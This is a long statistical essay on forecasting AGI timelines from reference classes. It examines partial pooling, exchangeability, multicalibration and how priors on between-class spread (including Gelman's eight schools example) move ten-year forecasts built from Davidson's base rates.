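Someone who rejects reference classes because the choice is subjective should also be uneasy about a causal model with 33 parameters, since the forecaster has to choose both the parameter values and the equations. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the project's earlier models at length, including their use of an accelerating curve for time horizons. The project then updated one of the models, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

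More recent data don't settle what shape the curve should have. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves by how well they predicted held-out data. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of the time horizon, the best curve was a pair of straight lines, the second steeper than the first, which suggests that progress sped up once instead of accelerating continually. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had leaned towards a similar explanation, that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from 2024 and wouldn't be able to keep expanding it at that pace.

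Changes to the equations can matter more than new data. With median parameters, the AI Futures Project's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point, partly because the team had found a bug and had previously ignored diminishing returns. Another year came from including compute for experiments, which the earlier model had left out. Lifland then added more time by judgement, in case the new model had undiscovered mistakes. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027.

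Such a model is also hard to test on the past. METR would like to test its version on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025. And a detailed model can make people overconfident. A comment under Manheim's essay describes forecasters of COVID-19 deaths who started with a rough exponential curve and allowed for large errors. When they switched to an epidemiological model and ran it a hundred times with different infection rates, they got a narrow range and trusted it more. The model's assumptions then stopped holding when schools reopened or people became more careful.

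### Updating a class-based prior on progress

The fact that "not yet" is too little evidence is a reason to add more evidence, which doesn't require discarding the prior. Bayes' rule shows how much the progress would have to count:

odds after = odds before × P(progress | AGI by 2036) / P(progress | no AGI by 2036)

A 4.6% chance means odds of about 1 to 21. To reach even odds, a forecaster has to think that recent progress was 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. This doesn't seem excessive, because people would have expected little of that progress if AGI were many decades away. Reaching 35–65% before 2028 from an annual rate of 1 in 370 is much harder, because it requires a likelihood ratio between roughly 200 and 700, and the evidence has to distinguish AGI next year from AGI in, say, 2032.

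Estimating these ratios requires some idea of how often progress like this would occur if AGI were still far off. A causal model can help, as can the record of technologies that seemed close and then took decades. The forecaster also must avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating growth in compute both as extra attempts at AGI and as a sign of progress.

Keeping the prior separate from the evidence makes it easier to see where people disagree. Tadepalli's doubts about METR's evidence would lower the likelihood ratio but not change the prior. Someone who thinks mathematical conjectures are a silly comparison for AGI would change the prior, and could then see whether that changed the updated forecast much.

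## Whether the classes can be treated as samples from one population

A hierarchical model can supply the prior for this kind of update only if it makes sense to treat AGI's rate and the classes' rates as draws from one distribution. This assumption is easy to accept for baseball players, who all do the same thing under the same rules, but engineering goals, transformative technologies and mathematical conjectures have much less in common.

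### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Partial pooling treats the classes and AGI as exchangeable, so swapping their labels shouldn't change any of the forecaster's probabilities. For example, the chance that engineering goals have a rate of 1 in 300 and conjectures 1 in 170 must equal the chance of the reverse. Exchangeability describes what the forecaster knows, so it can hold even when the classes themselves may be very different. Someone who sees 18 batting averages without names can treat the players as exchangeable even though one of them is Clemente, but a fan who sees the names can't.

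One way to test whether the classes are exchangeable is to hide their rates and ask the forecaster which class has the highest. A forecaster who can do better than a random guess doesn't regard them as exchangeable. If AGI and the classes were all exchangeable, every class would also be equally informative about AGI, apart from how precisely we know its rate, but Davidson thought engineering goals were much more informative than conjectures.

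The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why the assumption matters. Suppose a forecaster regards an endless sequence of yes/no outcomes as exchangeable. De Finetti proved that the forecaster's probabilities must then be the same as if the outcomes were independent, with a common but unknown chance p, and the forecaster had a prior F over p. The probability of a particular sequence of n outcomes with k successes is:

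P = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p)

A more general version covers quantities such as rates, where the unknown is a distribution instead of a single number. So if we regard the classes as exchangeable, we can model their rates as independent draws from an unknown common distribution, which is the basic structure of a hierarchical model.

But the theorem doesn't help us decide whether the classes are exchangeable. It also leaves the common distribution F unspecified, so F need not be normal. The theorem applies only to a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose we draw two balls without replacement from an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. The draws are exchangeable because both orders are equally likely, but the second ball always differs from the first, which independent draws from a common distribution can't guarantee. To apply the theorem to reference classes, we have to imagine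 an unlimited supply of further classes of the same kind, and it is hard to say what the hundredth would be.

Forecasters also have to judge exchangeability within each class. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, quote the statistician Philip Dawid on predicting an outcome for a person called Sam. If we regard Sam as exchangeable with everyone who shares certain characteristics, we can reasonably use the outcome's frequency in that group as his probability. But Dawid notes that this probability depends on which characteristics we choose, and that we may have to ignore other things we know about Sam. So a forecaster who assumes exchangeability has already taken a position on the reference class problem.

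Pooling dissimilar data can hide real differences and create false ones. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) compares brain scans of six dyslexic children with those of six other children at 15,443 locations. When Efron analysed the whole brain together, a standard method set to keep false alarms to about 10% of its findings picked out 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When he analysed the halves separately, it picked out 281 locations in the front and none in the back.

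Drawing the boundary another way changed the result again. Most of the 198 locations were near a band towards the front where all the scores were high. Efron analysed 1,956 locations in that band, compared each with the band's own typical score, and found nothing unusual. He could see the problem because he had thousands of scores to plot, but it would not be visible with only four reference classes.

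Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox*, call the question of when to combine estimates an important open problem. They would combine estimates of average height in northern European countries, because we already have reason to think the true averages are close. We have no similar reason to think that conjectures are resolved at about the same rate as engineering goals are achieved.

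### A case that belongs to several classes

AGI arguably belongs to all of Davidson's classes, whereas each baseball player appears only once in the data. A model that treats the classes' rates as separate draws leaves out this overlap, which can matter more than the rates.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so the chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. Pooling these figures would give an estimate between 1% and 90%, but the counts imply that he certainly paid. If he hadn't, nine other Scouts and two other Canadians would have, which makes eleven people when only ten paid.

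The best reply is to stop treating classes as the units of the model. Each past project can enter once, with its class memberships as features in a *multilevel regression*:

ln λ_i = α + β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + β₃x_i3 + ε_i

Here λ_i is the annual rate for project i. The feature x_i1 is 1 if the project was an ambitious engineering goal and 0 otherwise, and the other two features do the same for transformative technologies and unsolved research problems. Each β is the effect of a feature, and ε_i is the variation the features don't explain. The model is multilevel because the βs also come from a common distribution, so it shrinks poorly estimated effects. AGI gets a 1 for all three features. The forecaster only has to assume that projects are exchangeable after accounting for their features, which is much easier to accept.

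Borrowing from neighbouring cases works well when there are plenty of them. In the kidney data that Efron describes, only one of the 157 volunteers was 55 years old, with a score of −0.01. For a new donor of that age, Efron would rather use the regression line, which gives −1.46, because it also uses the data from everyone older and younger. Estimation is much harder for AGI because few or no other projects have all three features.

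The regression also needs many successes. The standard error of the logarithm of a rate is roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of successes. To distinguish a twofold difference in rates from chance at two standard errors, we need about 17 successes with the feature and 17 without it. At a success rate of 1 in 300 a year, 17 successes take about 5,100 project-years, such as 51 projects followed for a century. We also need data on failed projects, which Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies leaves out.

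So the regression is a better model than one that pools whole classes, but nobody has the data to fit it. Collecting the data would be a large but possible historical project.

### Who chooses the list

Partial pooling still requires forecasters to choose which classes to include, even though it is meant to spare them from choosing just one. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* pointed out that a set of N shares has 2ᴺ subsets, that each subset could cover many different periods, and that there is no limit to the other facts someone might use to define a class. The commenter concluded that we should distrust any neat prior over the possible classes, and that we should also widen our forecasts because the classes that come to mind depend on our past experience.

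Manheim replied that a good model matters more than good weights. If share prices follow something like a random walk, for example, a forecaster needs past cases only to estimate how much prices vary, so the exact choice of cases is less important. This is right about shares, but there is no comparably well-tested model of how long it takes to invent things.

A supporter of pooling can set a rule for including classes before looking at their rates, which would stop forecasters from adding classes until they liked the answer. The rule might admit every kind of goal with a published list of at least thirty attempts that gives starting dates and includes failures as well as successes. But probably only the conjectures among Davidson's four classes would qualify, which leaves no other class to pool them with. A looser rule would admit more classes but give its author more room to choose. Davidson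 published his rates in 2021, so the rule should also come from people who haven't seen them.

Supporters can also leave out each class in turn. With all three included, the typical rate is 1 in 188, the geometric mean of 1 in 300 for engineering goals, 1 in 170 for conjectures and 1 in 130 for transformative developments. This treats the last figure as an estimate, although it is really an upper limit.

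| Classes used | Typical rate |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 188 |
| Without engineering goals | 1 in 149 |
| Without conjectures | 1 in 197 |
| Without transformative developments | 1 in 226 |
| All three, plus ancient ambitions at 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 376 |

Removing a class never changes the typical rate by much more than a quarter, but adding one can change it more. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested including ancient ambitions such as immortality. If we give that class an invented rate of 1 in 3,000, the typical rate halves and the spread between classes grows from a factor of about 1.5 to about 4. Leaving classes out shows how much each listed class matters, but not how a missing class would change the result.

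A stricter version of the test is to leave out one class and predict its rate from the others. Conjectures and transformative developments together predict a rate of 1 in 149 for engineering goals, give or take a factor of about 1.3, so that class's own rate of 1 in 300 is a bad miss. But two rates provide very little information about the spread between classes. If the model were right and we knew all three rates exactly, we would still see a miss this large about a fifth of the time. The test would be much more informative with twenty classes than with three.

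### Counting the same evidence twice

The basic model assumes that each class adds new information. If two classes share most of their members, the forecaster counts those members twice. In the example of cost overruns on roads, railways and dams, dams had the largest overrun (80%), so entering their records more than once under different names would raise the pooled mean if τ stayed at 20 points.

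| Times the dams appear | Common mean | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 13 points |
| 2 | 51% | 12 points |
| 3 | 55% | 11 points |
| 10 | 68% | 8 points |

Entering the same dam records ten times moves the estimate towards the dams and makes it seem more precise, without adding any information. Few people would do this, but a forecaster could easily split mathematical conjectures into number theory, geometry and several other fields while leaving engineering goals as one class.

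Two of Davidson's four classes overlap heavily, because nearly all the high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 are also ambitious technologies. He didn't count the overlap twice, because he used the 2020 technologies only to check his answer. A hierarchical model that treated the four classes as separate would count it twice.

The usual correction is to let the classes' rates be correlated. If k equally precise classes all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide as much information about the mean as this many independent classes:

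k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Two classes with a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent classes, and two identical classes count as one. However, ρ is hard to estimate. We can count the members that two classes share, but the classes may also have similar rates for other reasons, such as the same research funding. The multilevel regression accounts for shared members automatically, because each project appears in it only once.

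### Total error and the one forecast that matters

The James–Stein theorem guarantees only a lower expected total error, and an example from Efron and Morris shows that individual estimates can still get worse.

"Stein's Paradox in Statistics" adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to a set of 18 batting averages. By Stein's theorem, shrinking all 19 figures toward their mean still lowers the expected total error, although the cars have nothing to do with baseball. As Vassend and colleagues explain, the results can be absurd. Suppose 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign. The mean of all 19 figures is about 27%, so shrinkage lowers the estimate for foreign cars. If we had recorded the 60% of cars that are domestic instead, shrinkage would have lowered that estimate too. Moving each figure a fifth of the way to the mean gives 37% foreign cars and 54% domestic ones, which add up to only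 91% even though every car is one or the other.

Vassend and colleagues imagine two people with the same evidence about the same three quantities. One wants the lowest total error and should shrink the estimates. The other cares about each quantity for its own sake, so the theorem is no reason for this person to shrink them. An AGI forecaster is like the second person. The theorem is even less relevant to AGI than to the cars, because it compares shrunken estimates with raw ones, and there is no usable raw estimate for AGI.

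Supporters of partial pooling can reply that they don't need James and Stein's theorem. If AGI and the classes are exchangeable and the rest of the model is right, the pooled estimate has the lowest expected squared error for each quantity separately, including the one for AGI. The case for pooling therefore depends on exchangeability.

Partial pooling requires the forecaster to believe that the classes' rates are related. Vassend and colleagues show that a Bayesian who thinks two quantities are unrelated should never let evidence about one change the estimate of the other, even to reduce the total error. They also suggest excluding baseball players already known to be outstanding, since pooling would make their estimates worse. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI differs from every class more than the classes differ from one another should exclude AGI for the same reason. But excluding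 AGI would leave it with no forecast at all, whereas an excluded player such as Clemente still has his own batting average.

### Rates that change

The hierarchical model also assumes that each class has a fixed rate. That assumption is now plainly wrong for mathematical conjectures, because AI settled many open problems in 2026.

The average over a long record barely reflects a recent change in the rate. Suppose mathematicians resolve 1 in 170 conjectures a year for a century, and then AI raises the rate to 1 in 10. After one year at the new rate, the average over the whole record is 1 in 147, which would be far too low for forecasting the next year.

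The implications for AGI are less clear. The faster rate partly reflects how good AI has become, so a forecaster who used it as a base rate and then updated on recent AI progress would count that progress twice. The simplest solution is to end the record in 2020, treat it as evidence about what people achieve without much help from AI, and use the later results only in the update.

Even with a clean prior, the old rates may not apply to the present. AI now helps with engineering as well as mathematics, so the rates for all the classes may be rising together. Partial pooling can't detect this from the old records. If every rate becomes five times as high, the differences between their logarithms stay the same, and so does τ. The model's forecast would then be too low but show no more uncertainty. One could add a term for changes that affect every class in the same year, but estimating it would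 require recent data on several classes, and only mathematics has produced many results so quickly.

Höltgen gives a more general reason to worry about drift. Suppose a forecasting method is wrong by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of cases. It would appear to be wrong by 5 points or less in no more than about 10% of samples of 200 cases and 0.4% of samples of 500. A good record on hundreds of cases is therefore strong evidence about other cases *from the same population*, but much weaker evidence if the population has changed since.

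### Requiring consistency with every class

Roth and Tolbert describe a way to use many classes without assuming that their rates come from a common distribution. They start with a model that gives each case a probability, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital. The model is consistent with a class if its average prediction for that class is close to the outcome's actual frequency in the class. A model is *multicalibrated* if it is consistent with every class on a list.

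Suppose a model gives every patient a 20% chance of returning, but 35% of patients over eighty return. We add 15 points to the prediction for everyone over eighty, then check patients with diabetes, patients who live alone and so on. Each correction lowers the average squared error by the square of the gap between the class's average prediction and its actual rate, times the class's share of all patients. If a tenth of patients are over eighty, the first correction lowers it by 0.15² × 0.1, or about 0.002. A later correction can reopen a gap in a class we already corrected, so we may have to go through the list several times. But the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

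This avoids several of the problems with pooling. Patients can belong to any number of classes, and including the same class twice does no harm, because the model only has to meet the same condition again. The list of classes can be very long, since the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. But each class has to be common enough to check whether the model meets its condition.

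Two models can be consistent with the same classes and still give different predictions for individual patients, as often happens in medicine. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three standard heart disease risk scores, in which the advice on whether to take aspirin depended on the score used for at least 60% of the patients who might receive it.

Roth and Tolbert explain how more data can settle such disagreements. We form one group of patients for whom the first model's prediction is much higher than the second's, and another for whom it is much lower. The models' average predictions are far apart in each group, so at least one model must be wrong about that group's average outcome. We take the larger group, find out what happened to those patients, correct whichever model was wrong, and repeat. In one example, getting two fairly accurate models to agree to within 5 points on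 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

A hospital can collect outcomes for many patients, but the arrival of AGI is a single event. If one model gives it a 5% chance by 2036 and another gives it 50%, there is no group of similar disagreements to check. Even with thousands of other technologies in the data, AGI could be among the 5% of cases on which the models still disagree. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve the reference class problem for individual predictions.

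Alfred's case shows how easily a small change in the data can remove an exception. A model that exactly matches the payment rates for everyone at the rodeo, for the Scouts and for the Canadians must give Alfred a 100% chance of having paid. If eleven people had paid instead of ten, including the same numbers of Scouts and Canadians, the model could give him any chance from 0 to 100%.

Forecasters could still apply one method to many technology questions that resolve sooner, correct it until it was multicalibrated, and then use it for AGI. Höltgen thinks calibration on a handful of high-stakes predictions is too much to hope for, though a good record gives some reason to trust the next prediction. How strong that reason is for AGI depends on how similar AGI is to those technologies.

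## How far the prior decides the answer

Even if a forecaster accepts that the classes are similar enough to pool, the hierarchical model still needs a prior for the between-class spread τ. With only four classes, that prior might decide the forecast. The calculation below uses Davidson's classes to check whether it does. It is an illustration with some crude assumptions, and like Davidson's own calculation, it ignores everything AI systems can now do.

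### The same inputs, pooled and unpooled

The inputs are annual rates of 1 in 300 for ambitious technologies, 1 in 170 for conjectures, 1 in 130 for transformative developments and 1 in 100 for the technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. The last two are upper limits, but the calculation treats them as estimates. Davidson thought people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more, so each rate gets a standard error of ln 3, or about 1.1, on the logarithmic scale. The true rate then has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

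AGI has a constant but unknown rate λ, and the chance of getting through n years without it is e^(−λn). For low rates this is almost the same as (1 − λ)ⁿ, and it never gives a probability above 1. At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is:

P(AGI by 2036) = 1 − E(e^(−80λ)) / E(e^(−70λ))

Here E is the average over the forecaster's prior for λ. A forecaster who uses a single class assumes that AGI's rate equals that class's rate, which is uncertain by a factor of three.

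| Class used alone | Annual rate | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies | 1 in 300 | 3.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 5.2% |
| Transformative developments | 1 in 130 | 6.1% |
| Technologies under development in 2020 | 1 in 100 | 7.1% |

Davidson's rule gives lower figures, such as 2.6% for a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. His 1 in 300 is the mean of the distribution for the unknown rate, while here it is the median. The distribution used here has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher, at about 1 in 164.

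To pool the classes, we give the common mean μ a flat prior, which favours no value in advance. All four standard errors are the same, so the best estimate of μ is the plain average of the four log rates. This makes the typical rate 1 in 160, whatever τ is. The uncertainty about AGI's rate does depend on τ. Using the formulas that Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, gives for predicting a new case, the variance of AGI's log rate is:

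τ² + (τ² + s²)/4, where s = ln 3

The second term is the uncertainty about the typical class.

| Between-class spread τ | AGI's rate typically differs from 1 in 160 by a factor of | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of no AGI in 70 years | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 63% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.3% | 58% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 4.7% | 55% | 3.7% |

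All three pooled forecasts fall between the lowest and highest single-class forecasts. In the first row, the typical rate of 1 in 160 is close to the rate for conjectures, yet the pooled forecast is 6.0%, compared with 5.2% from conjectures alone. The pooled forecast is higher because averaging four independent estimates halves the standard error, and a forecaster who is surer of the rate lowers the forecast less after 70 years of failure.

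### Why a wider spread lowers the forecast

As τ rises from 0 to 2, the long tail makes the chance of AGI in the first year more than six times as high but lowers the forecast for the next ten years by more than a third.

With τ at 2, the starting distribution gives an 18% chance that AGI's rate is above 1 in 20, and these high rates account for most of the chance of success in the first year. But a project with a rate of 1 in 20 has only a 3% chance of going 70 years without success, so after 70 such years the 18% falls to well under 1%. Over the same period, the chance that AGI's rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises from 21% to 38%, and a rate that low contributes almost nothing to a ten-year forecast. With τ at 0, neither extreme has much probability to begin with.

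Davidson's virtual successes have a similar effect, because having fewer of them means more initial uncertainty about the rate. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, his forecast for 2036, made from the end of 2020, is 5.1% with 10 virtual successes, 2.7% with 0.25 and 1.6% with 0.1. His forecasts drop further than the pooled model's, partly because his rule keeps the mean of the starting distribution fixed. The pooled model keeps the median fixed, so its mean rises with τ, which offsets some of the drop.

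The effect of τ also depends on the start date and the forecast horizon. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 leaves only 26 failures, and the ten-year forecasts are then 6.5%, 7.2% and 6.5% for τ of 0, 1 and 2. Some of the high rates are still plausible after 26 years, so a moderate increase in τ raises the forecast. Low rates matter more over a longer horizon. With failures counted from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 35%, 29% and 20% for the same values of τ. The single classes give between 22% and 37%, so for that date the choice of τ can matter as much as the choice of class.

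In a forecast of something that has never happened, a larger τ moves the central estimate as well as widening the interval. A forecaster who chose a large τ out of caution would end up more confident that AGI won't arrive in the next decade. Medical statisticians often regard a large τ as the safe choice, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid overstating the evidence for a drug. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) say in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that overestimating τ is in a sense the less harmful error, because it leads to less pooling and wider intervals.

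### What four rates reveal about the spread

Ideally, we would estimate τ from the data. The usual check is a heterogeneity statistic, which divides each class's distance from the mean by its standard error, squares the result and sums over the classes. If all four classes had the same true rate (τ = 0), this would average 3, one less than the number of classes. For Davidson's rates it is about 0.55. Even if τ were 0, there would be only a 9% chance of a figure that low.

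The four rates agree more closely than we would expect from their errors. The variance of the log rates is 0.22, while errors of a factor of three should produce a variance of about 1.21 on their own. Subtracting 1.21 from 0.22 gives a negative number, so the standard estimate of τ is zero.

Estimates of τ are often exactly zero, and researchers have good reasons not to trust them. Röver reports that 57% of the estimates in a large set of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, were exactly zero. Half of the meta-analyses in that literature combine three studies or fewer, and simulations suggest that real differences between studies often go undetected. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), a paper on how well experimental results hold up when repeated, notes that a proper prior on τ prevents estimates of zero even with a handful of studies.

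The evidence against larger values of τ is weak. The four rates are about twice as probable with τ at 0 as with τ at 1, and about seven times as probable as with τ at 2. Someone who initially thought that τ was probably about 1 would have little reason to change their mind. Even this evidence depends on the guess that each rate is uncertain by a factor of three. If the errors were smaller, the same four rates would support a larger τ.

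More data on each class would be of limited help. *A Flat Connection* (2026), a paper on fitting hierarchical models, notes that the spread is identified by the number of groups rather than the amount of data in each. If historians worked out all four rates exactly and they matched the ones above, the estimate of τ would be 0.47, but a 90% interval would still run from about 0.3 to 1.4. The classes typically differ from the mean by a factor of 1.3 at the bottom of that range and by a factor of 4 at the top.

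Another reason not to read much into the agreement is that Davidson chose all four rates himself, and he says he sometimes used his view of a reasonable final probability to constrain the inputs. That is a sensible way to reach a considered opinion, but it tends to bring the inputs closer together. Four historians who had each studied one class independently might have produced rates that differed much more.

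The same paper suggests calculating how much of each group's estimate comes from the common distribution instead of the group's own data. For a class in this example, the share is s²/(s² + τ²), or 55% when τ is 1. For AGI in 1956 it is 100%, because AGI had no record. The paper advises refitting the model with a different prior on the spread to see whether the estimates for such groups move. This check requires plausible priors to compare.

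### Gelman's eight schools

The best-known demonstration of these priors uses data on exam coaching. Eight American schools ran experiments to measure how much short courses raised students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which ran from 200 to 800. Each school's estimate had a large standard error, and the aim was to pool the estimates. The standard deviation of the true effects across schools is τ. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) set a realistic upper limit for τ of about 100 points, then compared several priors that statisticians had used when they wanted the prior to have little influence.

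With a uniform prior, which treats every value of τ as equally likely, the data supported a range of values below 20 points, with a small tail above that. The prior didn't seem to constrain the result.

The *inverse-gamma* prior did much worse. Statisticians liked it because it simplified the calculations, and they often set both its parameters to a small number such as 0.001, intending to make it uninformative. When Gelman set both to 1, the prior concentrated on values of τ between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior had almost the same shape. Setting both to 0.001 produced an even sharper peak near zero and distorted the answer further. Both versions would pull the eight schools' estimates much closer together than the data justify.

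Data can never rule out a τ of zero. Chance alone might explain the differences among eight estimates, so the probability of the data levels off at a positive value as τ approaches zero. The data therefore don't counteract a prior that piles up near zero. Making the prior's parameters smaller doesn't help, because the posterior never settles as they shrink. For the same reason, a uniform prior on the logarithm of τ puts all of the posterior probability at zero, even though it seems a natural choice for a positive quantity.

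An inverse-gamma prior would be just as arbitrary for reference classes, though it could err in the other direction. With both parameters at 1, it favours values between 0.5 and 5 in whatever units the forecaster uses. On a test with a range of 600 points, those values imply almost no difference between schools. For the logarithms of annual rates, they imply that classes typically differ from the mean by a factor of 1.6 to about 150.

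### Three schools, and the long upper tail

Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The uniform prior, which had worked well with eight, now gave a posterior for τ with an extremely long upper tail that included unreasonably high values. He also tried a *half-Cauchy* prior, which is highest at zero and falls off gradually, and set its scale to 25 points, a little higher than he expected τ to be. This prior removed most of the tail and hardly affected the result for values of τ below about 50 points.

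Three schools are so much worse than eight because the probability of the data falls more slowly as τ grows. When τ is large, this probability falls in proportion to 1/τ^(k − 1), where k is the number of groups. With eight groups it falls as 1/τ⁷, so enormous values of τ soon become negligible. With three groups it falls only as 1/τ². With two it falls as 1/τ, which is too slow for the total probability to be finite, so a uniform prior needs at least three groups to give any answer. Gelman recommended the uniform prior as a starting point for five groups or more. For fewer, he preferred the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy.

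Davidson's four classes fall just below that line, and statisticians have not agreed on a default prior for such cases. Polson and Scott argued in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the standard choice when a proper prior is necessary. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), lists the half-Cauchy among earlier options and says "now we're favoring unit half-normal". A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it makes very large values of τ much less likely than a half-Cauchy does. When an eye researcher with five clinical studies asked how to choose the scale of such a prior, Gelman replied that an informative prior can help with so few groups (*You don't need a retina specialist to know which way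 the wind blows* (2020)).

Recent papers mostly agree that the prior on τ should be more informative when there are few groups, but they disagree about how heavy its tail should be. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses half-normal priors because it has at least 100 sites, enough to estimate τ well, and describes the half-Cauchy as a common alternative when the data provide little information. Röver and colleagues studied meta-analyses of two to five studies and still focused on the half-normal. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns that a trial usually has too few subgroups to inform τ, and suggests half-normal priors somewhat tighter than usual.

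*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) still defends the inverse-gamma prior, but with its peak set at a value that earlier research supports. If τ is probably near 10 and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20, the prior for τ² peaks at 100. This avoids Gelman's objection, which was to inverse-gamma priors presented as uninformative, but it doesn't help someone who has no earlier research to use.

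### Choosing a prior for technology classes

Medical researchers do have earlier research on which to base a prior. Röver and colleagues describe one based on many past meta-analyses of odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without a treatment. On the log scale, this prior has a median of 0.28 for τ and gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 1.16. They also give a classification in which values from 0.1 to 0.5 are "reasonable", 0.5 to 1 "fairly high" and anything above 1 "fairly extreme".

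Nobody has compiled a similar collection for technologies, and there is no strong reason to expect the medical figures to apply to them. Trials of one drug are meant to measure the same thing, whereas reference classes for AGI are as different as mathematics and engineering, so a τ of 1 seems much less extreme for them than it does in medicine.

A forecaster can at least translate τ into something easier to judge. Röver and colleagues calculate how much two randomly chosen cases would differ.

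| τ | Typical ratio between two classes' rates | Range covering 95% of classes, relative to the typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.38 to 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.14 to 7.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 0.02 to 50 |

The forecaster then has to judge how far apart the rates for two comparable kinds of project are likely to be. A typical ratio of 2 or 3 sounds plausible, and 7 sounds high but not absurd. But anyone who has read Davidson's report already knows that his four rates differ by a factor of three at most. If that knowledge influences the prior, the forecaster uses those rates twice.

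Here is how several reasonable priors affect the pooled forecast. The half-normal with a scale of 0.5 is a common choice in medicine, and the one with a scale of 1 is Gelman's later default. The half-Cauchy has the same median as the half-normal with a scale of 1, which lets us compare their tails.

| Prior on τ | Median of τ after seeing the four rates | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
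|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Half-Cauchy, same median | 0.3 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Uniform | 0.7 | 3% | 5.1% |

The data are weak, so the posterior for τ depends heavily on the prior. Its median is more than twice as high under the uniform prior as under the tighter half-normal. The uniform prior leaves a 5% chance that τ is above about 3.6, in which case classes would typically differ from the mean by a factor of nearly 40. Gelman found the same problem with three schools.

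Yet the ten-year forecast ranges only from 5.1% to 5.9% across the priors, a much smaller difference than between fixing τ at 0 and at 2. This is because each prior averages over many values of τ, and the four rates reduce the weight on the largest ones. The seventy failures then remove most of the fast rates that a large τ makes possible. A prior that is clearly too wide gives a bad estimate of τ and a first-year chance about three times as high as the others, but a similar forecast for the coming decade.

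### Thin and heavy tails

The half-normal and half-Cauchy rows are almost identical, although the half-Cauchy has a much heavier tail. Röver and colleagues compare versions that both have a median of 1. τ has a 5% chance of exceeding 2.9 under the half-normal and 12.7 under the half-Cauchy. Before any data, the half-normal implies that 95% of classes have rates within a factor of about 25 of the typical one, while the half-Cauchy implies a factor of about 24,000.

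With four classes, the probability of the data falls as 1/τ³ when τ is large, fast enough to make the half-Cauchy's tail unimportant. With only two classes, it would fall as 1/τ, and the prior's tail would have much more influence. A forecaster who leaves out Davidson's upper limits and pools only his two actual estimates (1 in 300 and 1 in 170) has just two classes, and shouldn't use a uniform prior.

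The one advantage of heavy tails is that they let surprising data override the prior. If someone added a class with a rate of 1 in a million, a tight half-normal would still favour similar classes and pull the estimate for that class a long way towards the others. A half-Cauchy would allow a large τ more readily. The disadvantage is that a heavy-tailed prior does less to rule out absurd values when the data are not surprising. Neither effect is large for the four rates here.

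### Which choices move the forecast most

If the prior on τ matters so little, something else must account for most of the disagreement. The next table starts from the pooled forecast of 5.2%, with τ at 1, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| All four rates are a third as high | 2.6% |
| All four rates are three times as high | 8.8% |
| Use only the class with the lowest rate | 3.6% |
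| Use only the class with the highest rate | 7.1% |
| Add ancient ambitions at 1 in 3,000 | 3.7% |
| Leave out the two upper limits | 4.1% |
| Count failures from 2000 instead of 1956 | 7.2% |
| Set τ to 0 | 6.0% |
| Set τ to 2 | 3.7% |
| Replace τ = 1 with one of the four priors above | 5.1% to 5.9% |

An error shared by every class has the largest effect. The pooled model assumes that the four errors are independent, so a rate that is too high in one class is probably offset by one that is too low in another. But the same person derived all four rates, and a habit such as overlooking failed projects would push several in the same direction. The model can't detect a shared error like this, just as it can't detect a change that raises every rate at once.

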